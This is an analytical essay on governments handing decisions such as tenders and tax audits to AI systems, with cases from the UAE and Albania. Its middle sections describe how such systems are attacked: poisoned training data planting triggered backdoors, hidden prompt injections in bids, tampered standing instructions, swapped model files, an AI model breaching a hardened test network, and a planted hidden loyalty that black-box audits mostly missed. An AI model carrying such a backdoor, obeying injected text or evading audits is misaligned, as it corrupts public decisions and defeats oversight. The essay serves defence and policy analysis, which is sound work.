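# When an AI That Governs Is Hacked, Corrupted or Shut Down, and Whether People Can Take Its Place

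## What does it mean for an AI to govern, and what is the human fallback?

A governing AI is an artificial intelligence system whose outputs settle, or in practice determine, decisions that a state makes with public authority, such as which company wins a road contract, whose tax return an auditor opens, or who gets a housing benefit or a building permit. Several governments have begun to hand such decisions to software because they want speed and lower costs, and some also hope to escape the bribery and favouritism of human officials. But outsiders can attack the software, the people who run it can misuse it for their own ends, and it can stop working. The usual reassurance is that people will be there to make up for the system's failure, and any arrangement in which they are supposed to do so is a human fallback.

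Whether an AI governs depends on what it settles, whatever its title. Albania has an AI minister, but a risk score may govern more than a minister does if the clerks who receive it always act on it. This can happen without any announcement, as it has in Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. Private insurers run part of Medicare and widely use algorithms to review, approve and deny coverage, sometimes against a physician's recommendation, according to *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, a December 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security. Schneier and Sanders conclude that people are already governed *with* AI and will not be fully governed *by* it anytime soon. That seems fair, but being governed "with" AI can mean many different things.

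### Three degrees of handing over

At the lowest degree of governing, the AI advises an official, who reads its output along with everything else in the file and then decides. At the next, the AI's output becomes the decision once an official approves it. At the highest, the AI both decides and executes, sending out the contract or moving the money without anyone approving it first.

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out a similar scale for tax enforcement, using terms from the debate about military drones. With a human "in the loop", algorithms pick people to audit only when an official asks. With a human "on the loop", the software constantly sorts through data and issues recommendations, or even arrest warrants and court summonses, which officials can carry out or ignore. With humans "out of the loop", the machines do everything.

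*Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance* uses the term "algorithmic decision-making" both for software that aids decisions and for software that makes them. This loose usage is partly justified, because a system can shift from one role to the other. If officials never reject a system's advice, the system is in effect making the decisions, even if its formal role is advisory. One way to tell which role a system plays is to count overrides, meaning decisions by an official that depart from the system's output. But a low count is ambiguous, since it may mean that officials have stopped checking the output or that the system is usually right.

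### What the system consists of

A present-day system is built around a model, a program that turns an input, such as a bid document, into an output, such as a score or a written recommendation. The output depends on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, stored in a file. A computer sets the weights through training. It runs the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights a little each time, so that the outputs come closer to the ones the model's makers want. Nobody writes down the rule the finished model follows, and its own engineers often cannot explain why one bid scored 71 and another 64.

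Instructions are the ordinary-language text that the model receives with each case, such as a statement that price should count for 60 per cent of the score. They usually come from the operator, the body that runs the system and can change its instructions, data, permissions or version. An agent is a model with tools and permission to use them, so it can take a series of steps such as opening files, sending messages or placing an order. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) defines agents by their ability to make decisions and pursue goals with limited supervision.

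Every award therefore depends on the weights, the instructions, the data and the permissions. Someone who changes any of them can change the awards while the system looks the same from outside, and with a single AI, one edited line takes effect in every office at once. A government department staffed by people has no real equivalent, because a minister who wants a hundred officials to favour one supplier has to persuade or frighten many of them, and some will reveal it.

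### The United Arab Emirates: what is announced and what runs

The United Arab Emirates has one of the boldest public programmes. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. The official text, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making", which is the highest degree of autonomy on any reading. It lists the benefits as lower costs, higher productivity, speed and accuracy. Over those two years, ministers and directors general will be assessed on how well and how fast they adopt the technology.

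The first four agents followed on 20 May 2026 and are much more modest. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes a procurement agent that supports purchasing teams and streamlines the search for suppliers, and a tax auditing agent that improves the checking of data and the review of returns. A third agent gives customer service staff quick access to information, and a fourth manages IT services and helps technical teams with faults. By the government's own account, the procurement and tax agents advise, and the description doesn't mention any agent awarding a contract or issuing a tax bill.

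Later reports suggest the same. In September a finance ministry official said the ministry was still exploring where agents could help with procurement, budgets and payroll. Khaleej Times' *UAE ministry explores Agentic AI to streamline financial services* (2026) adds that the ministry's consultation covered the safeguards needed before moving from testing to implementation. In April the Federal Tax Authority received its order to begin preparing. In late November it was holding a hackathon to come up with agent-based tax tools, with students among the 100 participants, according to *Federal Tax Authority organises Agentic Tax Hackathon* (2026) from WAM, the state news agency.

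On 25 November, the day of that report, the cabinet approved a full strategy. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), the strategy's targets include at least halving the time government operations take and improving the "quality and accuracy" of outputs by 90 per cent, without a stated baseline. The cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform where federal bodies will build and run their agents, with a single gateway for all access. Two days later, Gokulan (2026) reported in *UAE's next AI leap* that 17 outside partners had joined FedAI.

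The wording of the main target has softened, and half of government is now to move to models "supported by" agentic AI. The change may only be a drafter's choice of phrase, but it affects what counts as success. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, a finance company's chief information officer, says that 50 per cent is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, but that full autonomy in complex areas is much harder.

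The firmest figures for daily operation come from two systems that predate the May launch. Zawya's *Ministry of Finance wins Procurement Excellence award at the World Procurement Awards* reports that more than 50 federal bodies buy through one AI-powered procurement platform, which the finance ministry credits with cutting the time for catalogue purchases from more than 60 days to under six minutes. These are the ministry's own numbers, from a notice about a prize. They cover speed and money, but not how much of the choosing the software does. Buying a listed item from a catalogue is also much simpler than judging rival bids for a bridge.

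The other system refunds sales tax to departing tourists at self-service kiosks. Zawya's *UAE tax system adopts proactive, smart solutions to serve society* describes the processing as fully automated, averaging one minute and ten seconds per request in early 2026. This software does make and carry out decisions, though the sums are small and the rules simple. Having AI govern tenders and tax audits in the Emirates is still a plan, with a deadline in the spring of 2028.

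### The case for AI rule, and what it assumes

The case for going further starts with the faults of human decision-makers. Some officials take bribes or favour a cousin's firm, and some mark down applicants from certain districts without noticing. Two officials reach different answers on the same file, tired people make mistakes, and files wait for months. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, lists fatigue, ignorance, self-deception and dishonesty among the human faults that automated politicians are supposed to avoid, and notes that software is hard to bribe. Danaher adds that tax agencies are often short of staff, and that individual officials cannot always see the connections between separate pools of financial data. An algorithm can search those pools without tiring. It might also be less prone to unconscious bias, though Danaher cautions that programmers can write their own biases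 into the code.

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, turns this sort of complaint into an argument with three premises:

1. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics.
2. It should implement the policies that come out best on that test.
3. In certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic questions, AI is better than people at finding and enacting those policies.

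The provisional conclusion is that AI should have the power to find and enact them. Sætra does not claim that the third premise is already true. To set aside technical doubts, Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin that takes in goals and constraints and returns decisions, and asks whether the society should use it. Rigorous tests have shown that the box beats human experts, and no major errors have turned up, but nobody can work out how it reasons.

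Sætra considers five objections to the proposal (people need politics, legitimacy requires participation, machines have no morality, their reasoning is opaque, nobody is accountable) and finds that none defeats it, provided that people keep control of society's basic goals and that there are mechanisms of control and backup in case the AI fails or the society wants to use less of it. Sætra notes that the Covid-19 pandemic threw off many models that had learned from normal behaviour, and that a real system, unlike the box, has makers with interests of their own.

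A well-known philosophical defence of AI rule depends on a working backup, but gives it little more than a paragraph. If people cannot step in, one of the defence's conditions fails. Lechterman also links the case for AI rule to reliability. On this account, anyone who values democracy only for its results has good reason to refuse AI power while it is vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. Once engineers overcome that and AI's other limitations, the same person would have to regard handing over power as a moral obligation.

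Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in public decisions. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both and so threatens legitimacy, even where outcomes improve. In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public. Algorithms do not seem to be bound by such duties in the way that human rulers are, so Volkov concludes that critics need new grounds for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate.

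Whoever is right about legitimacy, an official who cannot follow an AI's reasoning will struggle to tell a sound decision from a corrupted one. Danaher's best illustration comes from Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products lie side by side. This is efficient, but workers cannot find their way around the shelves without the algorithm's directions, and they could probably ship very little if it went down.

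### Two ways to fail, and two kinds of people in reserve

That warehouse on a bad day would be an example of an availability failure, in which the system stops or its users can no longer reach it. In an integrity failure, the system keeps working, but its decisions are wrong or someone has altered them. People notice an availability failure within minutes, but during an integrity failure the system may appear to be working normally. The Emirati tax authority reports a "system readiness index" of 100 per cent for its refund kiosks, up from 99.99 per cent the year before. That index appears to measure availability, so the kiosks could score just as well even if they paid every false claim.

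The human fallback also comes in two kinds. A standby fallback is a group of people who take over the work when the system fails, as hospital staff go back to paper charts in a power cut. It mainly addresses availability failures, and its weakness is deskilling, in which people lose a skill because a machine now does the work that kept them in practice. Human intermediaries stand between the system and the public during normal operation. They receive the system's output and must approve it or carry it out. They mainly address integrity failures, and their weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and discount the evidence against it.

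Official statements often don't distinguish between people who serve as intermediaries for an AI and people who could take over from it. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge of the Emirati programme, has said that agentic AI "does not replace people" (Zawya, *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*). The tax authority plans for its staff to concentrate on strategic planning, oversight and innovation, according to WAM's *Maktoum bin Mohammed chairs FTA Board of Directors meeting* (2026). Oversight may make them intermediaries, but it does not give them the regular practice at assessing tax that they would need to take over.

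Intermediaries also face a dilemma that better training alone will not resolve. If they follow a corrupted system, they pass its corruption on to the public, but if they use their own judgment, they may bring back the bribery, favouritism, inconsistency, error and delay that the system was meant to prevent.

A hypothetical country awards 2,000 public tenders a month. A hundred officials used to do this work, handling 20 tenders each. Now an AI reads the bids, scores them and names the winners, and only 20 officials remain. As a standby for the AI, they could handle 400 tenders a month at the old pace, a fifth of the load. As intermediaries, they would each have to approve 100 awards a month, five times as many as an official used to decide. One bad instruction to the AI can affect all 2,000 awards a month, whereas one corrupt official in the old office could affect 20.

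## How can a governing AI be hacked or corrupted?

One of the 2,000 tenders the hypothetical country's AI settles each month is for repairing a bridge. The AI scores company A at 71 and company B at 64, so A gets the contract. Someone who wants B to win can interfere at six points, the earliest long before the repair was planned. Different people can reach each point, and at some of them a single change would also alter thousands of other awards.

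| Point of attack | Who can reach it | What one change can affect | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose text the developer collects | Every case that contains the attacker's trigger, in every office that uses the model | Records of where the data came from, and filters |
| Later training | The developer's staff, data contractors, the operator's own engineers | The same, for everyone who uses that version | Signed versions, and approval by more than one person |
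| Standing instructions | The operator's administrators | All 2,000 tenders a month | Separation of duties, so that nobody can make a change alone |
| Records the AI consults | Whoever keeps the registers, and intruders | Every tender that draws on the altered record | Restricted editing, and a trail back to the source |
| The bid itself | Any bidder | One tender, or every tender in which a bidder reuses the text | Limits on what the model may do |
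| The channel that carries the decision | Network and database administrators, and intruders | One award or all of them | Signed decisions, and a comparison with the contracts issued |

### Poisoned training data

Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Data poisoning means planting text there so that the model learns something its developers did not intend. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, for instance when the input contains a particular phrase (the trigger). A model with a backdoor might score bids fairly for years and favour company B only when its bid contains an odd product code.

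Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1 per cent, to corrupt the model. For a large model that is a vast quantity of text, so size seemed to offer some protection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI; the AI company Anthropic; and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

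The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the bigger models received far more clean text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred tokens of gibberish. If the attack worked, the finished model would write normally until it reached the trigger and then produce nonsense.

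The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how improbable each successive token is. A rise of 50 means the text is visibly damaged, and the poisoned models' perplexity rose by more than 200. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

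Rigging the bridge award would take a more complex backdoor than one that produces gibberish, though. It would have to recognise company B, raise its score by a believable amount and leave everything else unchanged. In its account of the study, Anthropic says earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce faulty code or bypass safety rules than ones that produce nonsense. The largest model in the study was also much smaller than today's leading models, which have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The team did not check whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

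*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later training, using models that learned to turn plain-language requests into computer commands. The researchers poisoned the initial training data, then put the models through the full course of later training on clean data. The backdoor from the more effective of their two poison designs survived in models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. The poisoned models never produced the planted output on a standard set of ordinary requests, so routine testing would have found nothing. But the poison made up 0.1 per cent of the data, about 600 times its share for the largest model in the 2025 study. Neither experiment shows that a few hundred documents can plant a lasting and useful backdoor in a large model.

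One person with no inside access has poisoned a real AI model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used that text in training its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. The paper calls this kind of attack "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the text gets past the filters or has the desired effect. That makes it a poor way to rig a single decision, such as who wins a bridge contract, but a foreign intelligence service that wants a hold on many governments' systems might find the odds acceptable.

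The main defences are filters that remove suspect text and provenance records that show where each document came from and when. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how good a filter would have to be, using the example of a very large model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text. To get 250 documents' worth of text past it, an attacker would have to plant about 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029 per cent of the total. Real filters also remove good text, which makes the model worse.

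Anthropic is more hopeful and thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender. The attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This advantage helps only those who can do the inspecting, and a government that buys a finished model usually has to take the developer's word about the training data.

### Later training and swapped files

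After the initial training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller, selected sets of examples. A government might then fine-tune it again on past tenders and their results. If officials favoured their friends in those tenders, the model can learn the same preference, even without an attacker.

Fewer people can reach this data than can post on the web, but they need to change very little of it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2 per cent) created a backdoor that worked on more than 90 per cent of prompts with the trigger and almost never without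 it.

An operator cannot rely on further training with clean data to repair a model of unknown history. Such training removed the problem in the *Sequential Data Poisoning* experiments, at least when less poisoned data was used. But Souly and colleagues found that it weakened one of their backdoors slowly and at uneven rates, and the backdoors in the 2026 study of command-writing models survived it. Filtering the training examples may not help either. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a second AI failed to pick out the poisoned examples even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for.

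Someone with access to the servers could skip the training and replace the approved model with a poisoned copy. A good defence is to check the file of weights using a hash, a short fingerprint produced by a standard calculation. Changing even one weight changes the hash. The developer signs the approved model's hash with a secret key, and the operator's machines check the model against the signed hash before running it and periodically afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining this with a rule that several people must authorise any new version.

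A valid signature shows that the running model is the one somebody approved, but not that they were right to approve it. If the model already had a backdoor when it was approved, it will still pass the check. Fingerprinting also doesn't work well during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

The mathematics behind signatures may also be vulnerable. According to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, the US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that recent discoveries by AI companies pose "a significant threat" to cryptographic systems. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to aim to finish moving to stronger methods by January 2031. A government that starts signing its models now would do well to use those methods from the start.

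### Instructions, records and bids

Standing instructions are probably the easiest part of a governing AI to corrupt. A government that buys a finished model has little say over its training but full control of these instructions, and changing them takes no technical skill. An administrator could favor company B by adding a line that tells the model to give extra credit for experience with a type of steel company B has worked with. The line could easily pass for ordinary policy. Banerjee and Aarne, who write mainly about the developers of the most advanced models, mention swapped instructions only in a footnote.

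The AI's instructions are also one of the easiest things to protect, because two people can read a page of instructions, while nobody can read billions of weights. If one official proposes each change, another approves it and neither can edit the log, a dishonest administrator needs an accomplice. This works only if the operator wants the arrangement and keeps to it.

A less obvious way to corrupt the AI is to alter the records it consults. To judge the bridge bids, it might look up each company's past contracts, and a clerk could delete two late projects from company B's file. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give a hypothetical example from an electricity grid, in which an attacker alters a source that an AI assistant consults, such as a technical manual or a supplier's notice. The assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching operation, and an operator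 under time pressure accepts it because it appears to follow procedure. Signed versions offer no protection against this kind of attack, because it doesn't change the weights or the instructions.

For such cases, Thapa and colleagues propose checks on where information came from and "bounded deployment". This means giving the AI narrow permissions and controlled access to tools, keeping a way to undo its actions, and requiring human approval at certain steps. These limits reduce the damage from a false record, but the AI will still treat the record as true. The record might also fool a human official, but not one who remembered the two late projects.

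Company B can also attack through its own bid. A language model receives its instructions and the bid as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish between them. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The text can be invisible to people, for example white letters on a white page. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 academic papers contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable review. A bidder has a similar motive to an author and often much more money at stake.

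The NCSC warned in December 2025 that engineers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, so designers should assume that some attempts will succeed. The model that reads bids should not be able to edit records or issue contracts. An ordinary program can calculate the price score from a number on a form, so hidden sentences in a bid won't affect that score. But if price counts for 60 per cent, the model still awards the other 40 points, and a successful injection could change enough of them to close company B's seven-point gap.

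### The channel, and how capable attackers now are

After the AI picks company A, a message carries the result to the system that issues the contract. Someone who controls the network or the database in between can replace A's name with B's, while the model's log still shows the correct decision. Signing each decision as the model produces it, or comparing the log with the contracts, prevents this. Both defences fail if the intruder also controls the signing key and the log. An attacker with administrator rights over the whole network might well control both, and could also rewrite the instructions and the records.

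Until recently, getting that far into a well-protected network took a skilled human team. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a test that suggests this is changing. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional research company, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. Its designers had not planted any route for an attacker to find.

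Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which each model started with a network connection but no login details. The testers told it only to recover the scrambled password of the research section's main administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models had to do original security research, which included forming and testing hypotheses and building or repairing tools.

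The conditions favoured the attacker. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. No security team was watching the network or responding to alarms, and one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the institute as saying that the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise".

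Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges but none in the top category, "elite".

Peter Haigh, a senior technical official at the NCSC, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. Help Net Security reports that he expects models with comparable skills to become openly available during 2027. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards.

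The price may be the most troubling figure for a governing AI. Even if breaking into a real network with live defenders cost a hundred times as much, $16,800 would be a small expense for a company hoping to win a bridge contract. The test suggests that a government should no longer assume its internal network is safe just because breaking in used to require rare skills. It does not show that an intruder, once inside, could alter contract awards unnoticed, which is probably harder.

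Attackers are already using AI against public bodies. In December 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, had been "AI-enabled". Some of the department's services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

### When the attacker already has the password

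Administrators can corrupt an AI without breaking into it. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The next day xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions at about 3.15 in the morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not say who had made the change.

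xAI already had a review process for such changes, and the person had got around it. The company promised extra checks so that employees could not alter the instructions without review, a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and publication of the instructions themselves. Separation of duties had existed as a rule, but the system had not enforced it. One edit affected conversations across the whole platform at once. Users noticed quickly because the replies were so out of place, which would not be true of an edit that moved tender scores by a few points.

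Rules of this kind are least effective against the people at the top. Banerjee and Aarne warn about executives in particular, who can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. A director seeking money or political power may be able to change the rule requiring a second signature, which a junior engineer would have to break.

### Albania's AI minister and the agency behind it

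In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of the cabinet in charge of public procurement. Diella had started as a chatbot that helped people with official paperwork on e-Albania, the state's online portal. Rama said it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). One in four Albanians who used public services admitted paying a bribe in the previous 12 months, according to EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies.

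Diella's actual functions have been much more modest. The government has repeatedly said the system works under human supervision and elected officials formally make the decisions, and EUISS describes its purpose as largely symbolic. As of August 2026, its role in tenders was still a plan. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), Rama has said that Diella will eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, and that its decisions will be open to audit, but the government has not fully explained how this will work.

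Charter 97, a news site, cites a more favourable analysis from December 2025, in which experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations found that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. It is hard to see how Diella could have done this if it was still not evaluating tenders eight months later, and judging by what it decides, it does not yet govern.

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed and controls Diella. The agency answers to the prime minister and runs much of the state's digital infrastructure, including e-Albania. In December 2025, three months after Diella's promotion, AKSHI's director and deputy director were under house arrest. SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, suspects them of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated the agency's tenders, according to Tirana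 Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025).

Prosecutors also allege that officials took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, and authorities have seized more than €40 million in assets linked to the alleged scheme. The director and deputy face charges of violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. The charges are unproven, and as of August 2026 prosecutors were still investigating and had not indicted any of the accused. IntelliNews notes that the tenders in question do not include Diella's development. A more recent Albeu report, *VIDEO/ Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*, says the director no longer holds the post and must report to prosecutors.

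The alleged methods show what an honest AI evaluator could and could not have prevented. Tirana Times' *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings* (2025) describes them using court documents. Officials allegedly kept most competitors out by requiring a security clearance for work that involved no classified information, including a tender for the civil aviation authority. Rivals who offered lower prices failed on the criteria. In August 2025, men posing as investigators kidnapped a businessman who kept appealing against AKSHI's tenders and threatened him until he agreed to withdraw his appeals.

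According to the article, Albanian officials normally set the maximum price for a contract by averaging estimates from several companies. The same companies then bid on the contract, so they have an incentive to give high estimates.

An AI that scored the bids in these tenders could have done its job perfectly and still produced the rigged result. It would have rejected the cheaper bidder for lacking the clearance, as the criteria required, and measured the remaining prices against an inflated maximum. It could have done nothing about a kidnapping. A system with a wider brief might have flagged a clearance requirement that served no purpose, but AKSHI's administrators would have set that brief and received the warning.

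Outsiders could also attack Diella. EUISS warns that its fame makes it an attractive target, and that attackers could try prompt injection, use stolen login details, or get in through its connections to other government systems. There are signs that Diella runs on OpenAI's models and Microsoft's servers, though no official document confirms this. If so, two foreign companies can change how it behaves, as AKSHI can.

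### Does automation remove bribery or move it?

Diella is software and can't take a bribe, so Rama's promise is true in a narrow sense. Automation also removes many small opportunities for bribery. A clerk who no longer chooses the winner can't sell that decision, and a company that used to pay 20 clerks for 20 contracts has to find another way. But somebody still writes the criteria and controls the instructions, and that person now has much more influence to sell. The Albanian Mechanism's *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* reports that control over tender procedures at AKSHI appeared to lie entirely with the director and the deputy. Those tenders were not automated, but the same two people headed the agency that controlled Diella.

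Replacing a hundred officials with an AI run by three administrators is arguably still an improvement, because auditors can watch three people more closely than a hundred. An administrator who wants to favour company B has to change something in the system, and a well-kept log will show the change, whereas an official who favours B can claim to have found its bid more convincing.

As a rough illustration, suppose that one person in 20 in the hypothetical country is corrupt, independently of everyone else. About five of the hundred officials in the old office would then be corrupt. Each official handles 20 tenders a month, so those five could sell about 100 of the 2,000. The office would almost certainly have some corruption, but only a limited amount.

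Suppose that three administrators run the AI and each can change its instructions alone. The chance that at least one is corrupt is about 14 per cent, and a corrupt administrator can reach all 2,000 tenders. Averaged over many such countries, 285 tenders a month are exposed, nearly three times as many as before. If every change needs the agreement of two administrators, the chance that at least two of the three are corrupt is 0.7 per cent, and the average exposure drops to about 15 tenders.

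On these assumptions, automation makes bribery worse if one person controls the system and much rarer if two people share control. The assumptions are optimistic, though, because a person who would refuse a small bribe for one contract might accept a fortune for control of all of them, and a criminal group has more reason to use threats when it needs to frighten only one administrator.

Colleagues are not independent either. They may share a boss or a patron, or one may have hired the other. If the three administrators are always either all honest or all corrupt, the second signature adds nothing. The average exposure returns to 100 tenders a month, the same as in the old office, but now comes from a 5 per cent chance of losing all 2,000. In Albania, the director and the deputy are accused of acting together. If they did, requiring both their signatures would not have stopped them, and an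 effective second signature would have had to come from someone outside the agency.

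## Would anyone notice that it had been corrupted?

If the hypothetical country's administrators agree to favour company B, the AI still reads every bid, produces scores in the usual format and names a winner on time. An altered award looks just like an unaltered one, and the losing company rarely knows what its score should have been.

The same thing can happen by accident. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) uses the term "silent degradation" for a model whose answers get worse while the service keeps running. In Shelby's example, a lender's credit-scoring model starts receiving applications from a new kind of customer. It still scores every application on time, and every measure of availability looks normal, but its decisions about the new customers are increasingly wrong. British regulators make financial firms set a limit on how long an important service may be disrupted, and a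 model that keeps running never breaches that limit. Shelby wants firms to set a limit on errors too, by deciding in advance how bad the answers must get before they treat the model as failed. Firms would then have to measure whether the answers are right, which is much harder than measuring availability.

Silent failures seem to be common. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) examined 36 publicly documented incidents and classed 53 per cent as silent, meaning people discovered them only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The true share may be higher, since the collection can't include failures that nobody discovered.

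One of Bajaj's cases is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which was ordinary software, not AI. From 1999, false shortfalls in its accounts led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. According to Bajaj, the checks failed because they relied on the system's output being correct. An auditor who compares the tender AI's awards with the AI's own scores would make the same mistake.

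Even a leading AI developer can miss faults in its own product. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent 0.8 per cent of one model's requests to the wrong servers, and 16 per cent in the worst hour. Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like the usual ones and the company's tests missed the fault, so it did not investigate until late August.

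The next spring, the company added a line to its coding tool's standing instructions telling it to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one measure, and the company removed the line four days after releasing it. Nobody was trying to hide either fault, whereas someone who wanted to favour company B could try different wordings until one passed the usual tests.

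### Watching inputs and results

The most obvious safeguard is to monitor the system's inputs and outputs. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect failing medical models, distinguishes two situations. If the right answers eventually become known, the operator can compare the model's recent accuracy with its accuracy in the original tests, and raise an alarm when it drops by more than a set margin. If the right answers don't become known, the operator can only compare recent outputs with those of an earlier period, which can show that the outputs have changed but not whether they are worse.

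Some methods try to pick out harmful changes without checking the AI's outputs against correct answers. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents one that worked on image and healthcare data, though its statistical guarantees hold only under certain assumptions.

It is often impossible to know whether a tender went to the best company. If company B wins the bridge contract, nobody will see how well company A would have done the work, and the quality of B's repairs may not be clear for years. Altering 20 of the month's 2,000 awards would also barely change the average score or price. Breaking the figures down by supplier makes tampering easier to spot. If company B usually wins five contracts a month and suddenly wins 25, someone should ask why. An attacker could avoid such a jump by spreading the awards over several companies and many months.

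Shelby adds that monitoring is much harder when an organisation rents its model from an outside company, because the organisation cannot see inside the model and the company may change the version without notice.

### Test cases and older copies

Auditors can also plant test cases whose answers they already know. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, did this with the federal marketplace for subsidised health insurance. According to the GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), its staff invented 20 applicants, and 18 of them still had coverage in September 2025, costing the government more than $10,000 a month. The results show that false applications could get through, though the GAO warns that they can't be generalised to all enrollees.

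The hypothetical country could likewise submit invented bids in which company A is plainly better. If the system chose another company, that would be strong evidence of a fault. Choosing A would prove little, because a backdoor might respond only to a product code the auditors never tested, and an insider who knew which bids were tests could have the system treat them honestly. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that audits mostly missed a hidden loyalty planted in test models, while checks on the training data did better.

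The auditor can also keep a copy of the approved model and its instructions, run the month's real bids through it and look for awards that differ. This can expose an edited instruction, a swapped model or a winner's name that someone changed on the way to the contract office. It misses anything that affects both the saved copy and the live system, such as a backdoor that was there at approval, a false entry in a register that both use or a hidden sentence in a bid. Models can also give slightly different answers to the same question, so the award in a close contest might differ even if nobody has tampered with anything.

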